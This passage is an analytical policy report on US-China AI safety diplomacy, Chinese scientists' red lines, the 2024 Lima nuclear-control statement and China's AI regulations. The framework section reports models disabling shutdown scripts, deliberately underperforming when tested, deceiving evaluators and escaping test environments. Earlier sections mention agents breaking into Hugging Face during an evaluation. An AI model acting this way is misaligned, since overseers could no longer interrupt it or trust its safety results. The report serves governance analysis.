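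At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the group turned to how states could check on developers and each other. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three main proposals. First, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents to each other and agree on contingency plans. Second, a developer whose model passed a capability threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. Third, research funds would pay for ways to verify safety claims, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Such a regime would belong at the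 fourth level of restraint, limits on development under verification, and goes well beyond anything Xi or Li has proposed.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Its statement said that some existing systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. The signatories, who included Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

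### London, and the lines already under strain

At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists focused on terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang among the signatories. They warned that attackers with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories asked states, "the US and China in particular", to recognise this as a common threat. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. These thresholds would be set in a legal compact rather than left to voluntary promises alone.

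The London statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. The scientists may have considered attacks by outsiders more urgent, or thought governments would find them easier to discuss. Five months later, Xi proposed to Trump that their countries work together against misuse, so the scientists' agenda had at least moved closer to Xi's.

The signatories disagreed with Beijing on open models, though. They argued that delays are especially important for such models because their release is irreversible. Three months later, Xi urged countries to encourage open source. Fu had defended open models against Bengio's warnings in February 2025, arguing that outsiders can find problems in them more easily. Yao and Zhang therefore signed a proposal that could slow something their government values, which makes it harder to dismiss them as its messengers.

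By 2026 AI systems had come close to some of the Beijing red lines and arguably crossed others. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could execute attacks that had once taken specialists weeks. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) adds that a Chinese open-source model helped contain the incident. The fourth red line was supposed to rule out the ability to carry out such attacks, whether or not the losses in this case were serious enough to count. The scientists could not stop anyone from building such systems, and had asked governments to do so.

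### Access to decision-makers

Yao has the most prestige of the four. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and dean of two Tsinghua institutes. Graduates of his elite undergraduate programme have gone on to work at leading Chinese AI start-ups. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. A few weeks later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He evidently felt able to say this to a Chinese audience at a conference the government strongly supports. In July 2025 he, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. The official account mentions safety but does not record whether they discussed loss of control.

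Xue has the most direct route into policy. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chaired the science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. In 2024 he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, two months before the Venice signatories used the same idea in the title of their statement.

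Zeng, a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models, and has served on a UN advisory body on AI. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. With Guan and other colleagues in Beijing, he has written his own proposal for red lines, which would constrain the people and organisations that build advanced AI as well as the systems.

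Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His influence probably comes more from his standing in industry and among scientists than from any formal advisory role. All four have worked closely with foreign researchers for years. Yao, Zhang and Zeng are among the many people credited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of AI risks led by Bengio.

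### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA gives these experts a shared platform. It launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris, and Fu presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had each hoped for that role. The government avoided choosing between them by backing CnAISDA, a coalition that includes Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Yao, Xue and Zeng appear among its leaders.

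CnAISDA is not set up to test models itself, and it imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, and one of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published evaluations of 18 models for dangers including deception and self-replication. But the members did this work as separate institutions, and CnAISDA, which mainly represents China abroad, adds little to their powers at home.

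MIRI calls CnAISDA "China's own AI safety institute", as the association calls itself, but a reader could take the phrase to mean a body with a budget and testing programme like those of Britain's institute. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed in July 2025 that the government supports the association. Singer and colleagues think the main motive was probably a wish to take part in global discussions, although they regard the experts' own fears as genuine.

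In the English version of the association's founding document, members propose to "set early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version is a little weaker because it refers to giving early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. These differences don't prove bad faith, but the Chinese text is the better place to start for learning what the association tells officials at home.

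### A panel on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to discuss runaway AI by video link with an audience in Washington. Two scientists based in the West, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, joined them. Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence that a superintelligence could be safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or a practical way to build one that was. Xue talked about diplomacy and said that existing agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Chinese officials could make the same complaint without committing themselves to anything.

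Two men with official advisory roles are unlikely to have spoken at a senator's event if Beijing had strongly objected, so the panel suggests that the government tolerates such warnings and perhaps finds them useful. It shows nothing more about Beijing's position. Sanders could not negotiate for Washington either. Wong, who describes the panel favourably, notes that two weeks later Trump said he and Xi had discussed possible guardrails for AI. But the leaders' meeting had its own diplomatic history, and Wong does not connect it to the panel.

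### From the scientists to the state

The Chinese researchers who attend these meetings are an unrepresentative group. Foreign organisers look for participants who take catastrophic risk seriously, and researchers who dismiss it have little reason to spend three days drafting a statement about it. Those who attend would probably sign regardless of what most Chinese scientists think, so their signatures are weak evidence of wider scientific opinion and even weaker evidence of the Politburo's views. The same few people also sign repeatedly, so the statements, like the leaders' speeches, are not independent evidence. Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's outlook a minority position within Chinese AI policy. Measuring how common it is among researchers would require a survey that includes people who never go to safety meetings.

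The selection may be getting narrower. Xiao, deputy director of a Tsinghua centre on international security, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities for direct contact, and that some worry that taking part could affect their future travel. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li's runner-up entry in an annual essay contest, concludes instead that joint research has intensified. Li's examples include the dialogues and the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. Both could be right if a small group of established experts keeps meeting while ordinary contact between laboratories declines.

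Even a representative group of scientists could not commit Beijing to limits. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments make the decisions. Far more Americans than Chinese signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the American signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Trump still rejected global AI rules three years later. Yao's signature therefore does not show that China is willing to accept limits.

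Hawks might object instead that Chinese scientists say what the state wants foreigners to hear. Li notes that Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving his own analysis or the government's message. But this objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the scientists have no influence. If they speak for the state, their calls for audits and registration are closer to an official signal, though possibly an insincere one, whereas scientists speaking for themselves are probably sincere but may be ignored. The London position on open models better fits scientists speaking for themselves, while much of what CnAISDA does abroad could be speaking for the state.

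Some evidence suggests that their ideas reach policy. The 2021 norms from Xue's committee included a demand that AI always remain under human control, and Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai in 2026. The phrase is broad enough to have come from many people, so the match is only suggestive. There is a closer match in CnAISDA's founding document. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue said that governments need "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and the Chinese text of the founding document used nearly the same phrase eleven months later. A proposal from an unofficial meeting had entered the programme of a body with government support. But some of the same people were involved in both, so this is evidence that they gained a platform, not yet that they persuaded a ministry.

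Other apparent successes are harder to credit to them. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Four months later the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. But the official explanation of that decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which was a red line.

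The best evidence that such fears reach China's top leaders comes from Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who is outside the usual group. He gave the expert lecture at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. Three months later he told the Shanghai conference that once AI controls its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI notes that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. The Party had chosen him to brief its leaders, so the selection problem with foreign meetings does not apply to him. However, it is not known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning, and he devoted only one slide to safety and governance in Shanghai.

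Advocates of scientific dialogue often point to Pugwash, the conferences at which Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits them with influencing several arms control treaties, including the partial nuclear test ban. He co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, so he has some stake in the comparison. Pugwash does show that scientists without authority can prepare ideas that governments later use, even in a closed political system. But the test ban came six years after the first conference, and only once Moscow and Washington both wanted one.

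## The 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons

Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. This is the one specific promise about AI and weapons that Xi has made with an American president. China had never made this statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The promise has an authority that the scientists' red lines lack, because it came from the two men who commanded the arsenals. It belongs to the third level of restraint, limits on use, but covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

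### How the wording reached Lima

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made much the same commitment alongside the United States that year. In February 2023, the State Department included this commitment in the first version of a declaration on military AI that it wanted other governments to endorse. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment.

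Washington had therefore sought some version of the wording for at least 21 months before Lima. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would work on AI risks but reached no agreement on nuclear decisions. In July 2024, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States after only one round, held the previous November. Its Foreign Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

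A hawk would see the suspension as a warning about any future AI treaty, since Beijing stopped talking about nuclear danger because of a quarrel over Taiwan. But Xi accepted the Lima sentence four months later, with that quarrel unresolved, so Beijing was at least able to keep the two issues separate. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, drew a distinction that may explain how. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers all the ways to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. China moved only on risk reduction, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that Beijing was still refusing to discuss warhead numbers in May 2026.

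Beijing had also turned down a similar promise two months before Lima. At a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action, and China did not. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* attributes China's refusal mainly to the document's language on human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, he would not speak for the Chinese side and said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

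China may have agreed in Lima because the text called for less than the one it had refused in Seoul. The Seoul document used the broad Western formula, which calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision. "Informing" covers the systems that detect an attack and advise a leader. The Lima sentence mentions only the decision. China may also have disliked signing a text that American allies had drafted, or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, as an equal. If China agreed because the wording was narrower, its position changed less than its refusal in Seoul and agreement in Lima suggest.

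### The readouts compared

Biden and Xi signed no document, so their agreement exists only in readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. The American text is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two texts on 17 November. The main one is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later. The official English versions compare as follows.

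| | White House | China, main readout | China, later overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi "affirmed" that countries must "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed" the need to do so, in the same ten words | They "affirmed" it, in the same ten words |
| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and international cooperation" | "enhance international cooperation" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer, enhance international cooperation" |
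| Military AI | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

The American and Chinese versions of the nuclear sentence share ten words in a row, which suggests that diplomats settled its wording in advance. The rest looks like two translations of one agreed text. The Chinese spokesperson confirmed the points on AI risk and military AI the same day, but a reader who saw only the main Chinese readout could easily conclude that Beijing had rejected them. In that more prominent document, the ministry chose to keep the nuclear promise and "AI for good" and to cut the sentence about caution in military AI.

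None of the three versions mentions AI in the nuclear clause itself, though the surrounding paragraph is about AI. Read literally, the clause would also forbid an automatic trigger that uses no AI. MIRI's memo of promising signals says Xi "publicly agreed that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons". That is a fair summary of the occasion, but "control of nuclear weapons" sounds like a broader promise than human control over the decision to use them.

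### The parts of a launch that the sentence omits

The Lima statement is not a treaty. It doesn't define "human control", set a penalty for a breach or provide a procedure for checking compliance. Checking would be very hard in any case. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether software inside a government's most secret networks could issue a launch order.

The promise also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Before a leader decides, sensors detect a possible attack, and staff or software judge whether the signals are real, work out what the enemy is doing, propose responses and match weapons to targets. After the decision, a communications network carries the order to the crews. A country could hand early warning, targeting and advice to AI systems and still keep the promise, as long as a person gave the final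 order.

That person might have only a few minutes to decide and no independent way to check the machines' output. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles. His presence helped because he knew enough to doubt the warning. A leader given a confident assessment and a recommended response by an AI system formally controls the decision but may have little basis for rejecting the recommendation.

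Before Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit, Chatham House suggested that the two governments share their assessments of how AI could cause escalation, discuss how to handle AI errors, and add AI emergencies to their crisis communications. These steps would mostly be exchanges of information, and they address dangers that the Lima sentence does not cover.

### Why agree to something neither side wants to do?

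Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and he did not claim that the agreement had prevented anyone from doing so. Even without an agreement, leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. The Chinese Communist Party is especially insistent on its command over the armed forces, so it seems unlikely to give the most important military decision to a machine.

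If Beijing never intended to automate a launch, it gave up nothing in Lima, and it could have made the same promise even if it would reject every serious limit on AI. The statement is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept a cap on its models, because a cap would require it to abandon something it is spending heavily to build.

The promise may still require China to give something up. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, although it apparently kept a few officers in the chain. The Soviets feared a first strike that would leave nobody able to retaliate. China has long had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and could have the same fear. Its resistance before Lima also suggests that it either saw some disadvantage in the promise or was holding out for something in return.

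Sullivan defended the agreement as a first step, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field. Chatham House likewise values the statement mainly for showing that major powers can agree on this subject, and says it reduced concern that they might automate launch decisions.

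How much reassurance the agreement should give is debatable. Each country is safer if the other keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons, so even a country that secretly plans to automate its own has a reason to encourage the other with a promise. Without verification, a suspicious general in either country can discount that promise. The agreement may be more useful inside each government, where officials who oppose automation can now cite what their president said.

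The American commitment was also uncertain. Biden had about two months left in office, and Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

### Military AI beyond Lima

The two governments have had several other chances to endorse limits on military AI. Three came at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits produce political documents with no legal force. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports who endorsed them. The United States ran a separate process from 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

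| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | Did not support | Did not support |
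| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Political Declaration shows how awkward the nuclear wording had become. Its first version included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped that clause before opening the declaration for endorsement in November 2023. More than 50 governments joined. China did not, even with the clause gone, perhaps because the declaration was an American project. The process held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, then stopped when the Trump administration took office.

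The 2025 UN resolution is probably the most revealing of these texts because it addressed a subject the Lima agreement omits, the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Mexico proposed it, and according to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Less than a year after affirming human control of the final decision, neither the United States nor China supported a resolution on the systems that inform and carry out that decision. RSIS attributes such reluctance to a general unwillingness among nuclear powers to accept conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, which seems a better explanation than anything peculiar to China.

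The document from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, was less demanding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published by Dawn. States were asked to share information about their national oversight only where this was "consistent with national security". Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the document at the close of the summit. The list of endorsing countries in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

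China declined to endorse the document even though it left out the nuclear commitment, so nuclear language can't fully explain Beijing's absence from these texts. By 2026, Beijing also had no American example to follow. In October 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had earlier supported, and objected to "centralized control" over a critical technology and American forces. Just Security reports that the January 2026 US military AI strategy places no limit on AI beyond "any lawful use".

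Hawks can fairly point out that China refused the Seoul text while Washington was still asking for such commitments. The refusal in Spain is harder to interpret, because China would have stayed out whether it had no interest in military limits or would accept them only if the United States did.

### Bessent's claim after Shenzhen

Two years after Lima, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a much broader promise. He had been with Trump in Shenzhen for the 19 November 2026 meeting with Xi, and the next day he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, he called the agreement very important and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

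No Chinese text is known to confirm this. State news agency Xinhua published the Chinese-language readout in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026). The readout has the same sentence on AI safety and human control as Xinhua's English version, and its only other mention of AI is Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence. Neither passage mentions military decisions, and the readout presents the safety sentence as Xi's proposal rather than as an agreement. It does record that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

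Beijing's silence is not a denial, since the main Chinese readout in Lima also left out the sentence on military AI and the spokesperson supplied it a few hours later. But after Shenzhen, more than two weeks passed without a known Chinese confirmation. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

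American summaries had also gone further than Chinese ones after the May 2026 summit. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. Xi may well have said something in Shenzhen that Bessent reasonably took for agreement, but nobody can hold Beijing to it without a Chinese text.

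The claim is also unclear because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch major operations "without a human being involved".

Either version would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to conventional war, but they would restrict armies very differently. Armed forces have practical reasons to let machines make small decisions. A drone whose radio link is jammed may be useless unless it can choose a target itself, and a missile defence system may have only seconds to fire. A rule that covered any military decision would forbid or slow down such systems, so both countries would give up capabilities they want. A Chinese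 commitment to that rule would be much stronger evidence of willingness to accept limits than the nuclear sentence was.

A rule for major operations alone would be a much smaller concession, since presidents already expect to order those themselves. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves a machine's list of targets is involved, even if he has no time to examine it. Like the Lima statement, Bessent's version does not define its main terms and has no known means of verification.

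Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. If the Chinese readout of that meeting included a sentence about military decisions, Bessent's claim would at least have the same standing as the Lima statement.

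## China's domestic AI rules

Outsiders can observe how Chinese regulators treat Chinese companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world. These regulations help show whether the government could restrain its AI developers and, separately, whether it wants to. A regulator that can take a chatbot off the market within weeks has power over companies, but it may have no interest in limiting how capable their models become.

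### How a public chatbot gets approved

China's main AI rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that also oversees online censorship, issued them with six other agencies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must file with the CAC if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". That phrase comes from older internet rules and in practice applies to almost any public chatbot.

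Approval usually goes like this:

1. The company works out which procedure applies. If it offers its own model to the public, it needs a full filing. An app that merely connects to another company's approved model goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office.
2. The company tests the service against a standard written by TC260, or pays an outside assessor to do it.
3. It sends the provincial branch of the CAC its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also get access to the model and put questions to it themselves.
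4. The national CAC reviews the file and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list. The law calls this a filing, but a company that launches without it risks being shut down, so it works as a licence.

TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. The assessor asks at least 300 of them, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent. A third bank has another 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample.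 Without this third test, a company could pass by making its chatbot avoid every question about China.

Eight of the 31 risks concern national security, "core socialist values" and other forbidden content, such as pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, the rights of individuals and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. In the same document, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass marks for those dangers. A 90 percent pass mark would make little sense for them anyway, because failing one time in ten is a nuisance when the failure is an offensive answer but a disaster when a model escapes its operators.

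The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the full filing by the end of 2024. A year later the total was more than 700, and about 400 other apps had registered through the lighter procedure.

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a model to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and use it to write code or run experiments, without filing anything under them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, not serving customers. If a Chinese laboratory had run the same test, the CAC would not have learned about it beforehand through these filings.

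### What changed between draft and final text

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023, when Chinese companies were hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. It relaxed most of the burdensome provisions within three months.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
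| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
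| Users' identity | Providers must verify real names | Dropped |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No separate fines, existing laws apply |

The final text kept the ban on content that undermines state power or socialist values. Its co-signatories included the economic planning agency and the science ministry, both of which want Chinese AI to grow. When regulators had to choose, they protected political control and gave way on provisions that might have slowed development. A hawk could reasonably expect them to make the same choice about a proposed limit on training.

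### Labels, companions and agents

Most later rules also deal with harms to users and the public. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated material both visibly and in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for the metadata label. These requirements help counter fraud, impersonation and rumours.

The rules on human-like AI services target chatbots that act as friends, lovers or other characters. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person step in when someone threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. The final rules appeared in April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that before the deadline, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that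 they would switch off customised agents on Doubao and Qwen, two of the most popular chatbots in China. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over their lost chat histories. ByteDance attributed its decision to product adjustments, but it scheduled the shutdown for the day the rules took effect.

The CAC's joint guidelines on AI agents, from May 2026, are the rules that come closest to addressing loss of control. According to a Reuters report that The Straits Times published in 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. They cover how companies build and run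 agents but don't limit how capable an agent may be.

| Rules | Date | Main concern | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Political content, discrimination, individual rights | No pass marks |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Fraud, impersonation, rumours | Not covered |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | General support for AI development and oversight | No new duties for developers |
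| Agent guidelines | Issued May 2026 | Security failures and improper actions by agents | Partly covered |
| Rules on human-like AI | In force July 2026 | Emotional dependence, minors | Not covered |

The amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law brought AI into one of the country's main digital laws for the first time, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers and is mainly a policy signal. Concordia AI sees it as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a general AI law.

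The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. By October, scholars and other experts had written drafts, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. But research and expert drafts are early steps in Chinese lawmaking. Chinese law does not currently require anything like a general licence to train powerful models.

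### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260 has discussed catastrophic risk much more openly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described version 1.0 as China's first such framework and noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks. In that version, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out the distant possibility that future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humans for control.

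In version 2.0, TC260 described how AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence and then seek resources and power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It treats the document as a guide to the thinking of technical experts and policy advisers, rather than that of the leadership.

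TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. Earlier versions described loss of control as something that might happen in future, but much of the discussion in version 3.0 is about behaviour that developers had already reported.

TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help make better AI systems. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (in the English wording MIRI quotes) about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control.

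In its list of model risks, TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may obtain system privileges and outside resources without permission, and may even "actively deceive evaluators, conceal its real abilities and refuse users' instructions" (translated).

A separate box describes incidents in which models reportedly kept working after an order to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

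Western researchers who worry about loss of control would recognise all of this. But the same document calls innovation and development the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where regulators are more tolerant of mistakes as companies try new products. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of computing infrastructure, because the controls could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

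The framework is not binding. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use in supervising companies. The 2024 document with the question banks was also formally only technical guidance, but it gained force because the CAC used it to decide which chatbots could launch. The CAC could do the same with version 3.0 by adding tests for deception and resistance to shutdown to the filing procedure. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release, shows that a CAC technical centre helped to write the framework, so the regulator at least has access to the relevant expertise.

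One state-backed tester has started to move in that direction. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added a "frontier safety" category to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the category covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. Shortly before, however, CAICT had published a method for ranking risks by severity of harm and other factors, and it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

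### Planning for an accident

China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. The central government's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI security. That September, TC260 published guidelines for classifying AI incidents by type and severity and responding to them. Concordia AI notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. A company could use them to handle a data leak or large amounts of illegal content, but they offer much less help with an AI agent that has copied itself onto computers abroad.

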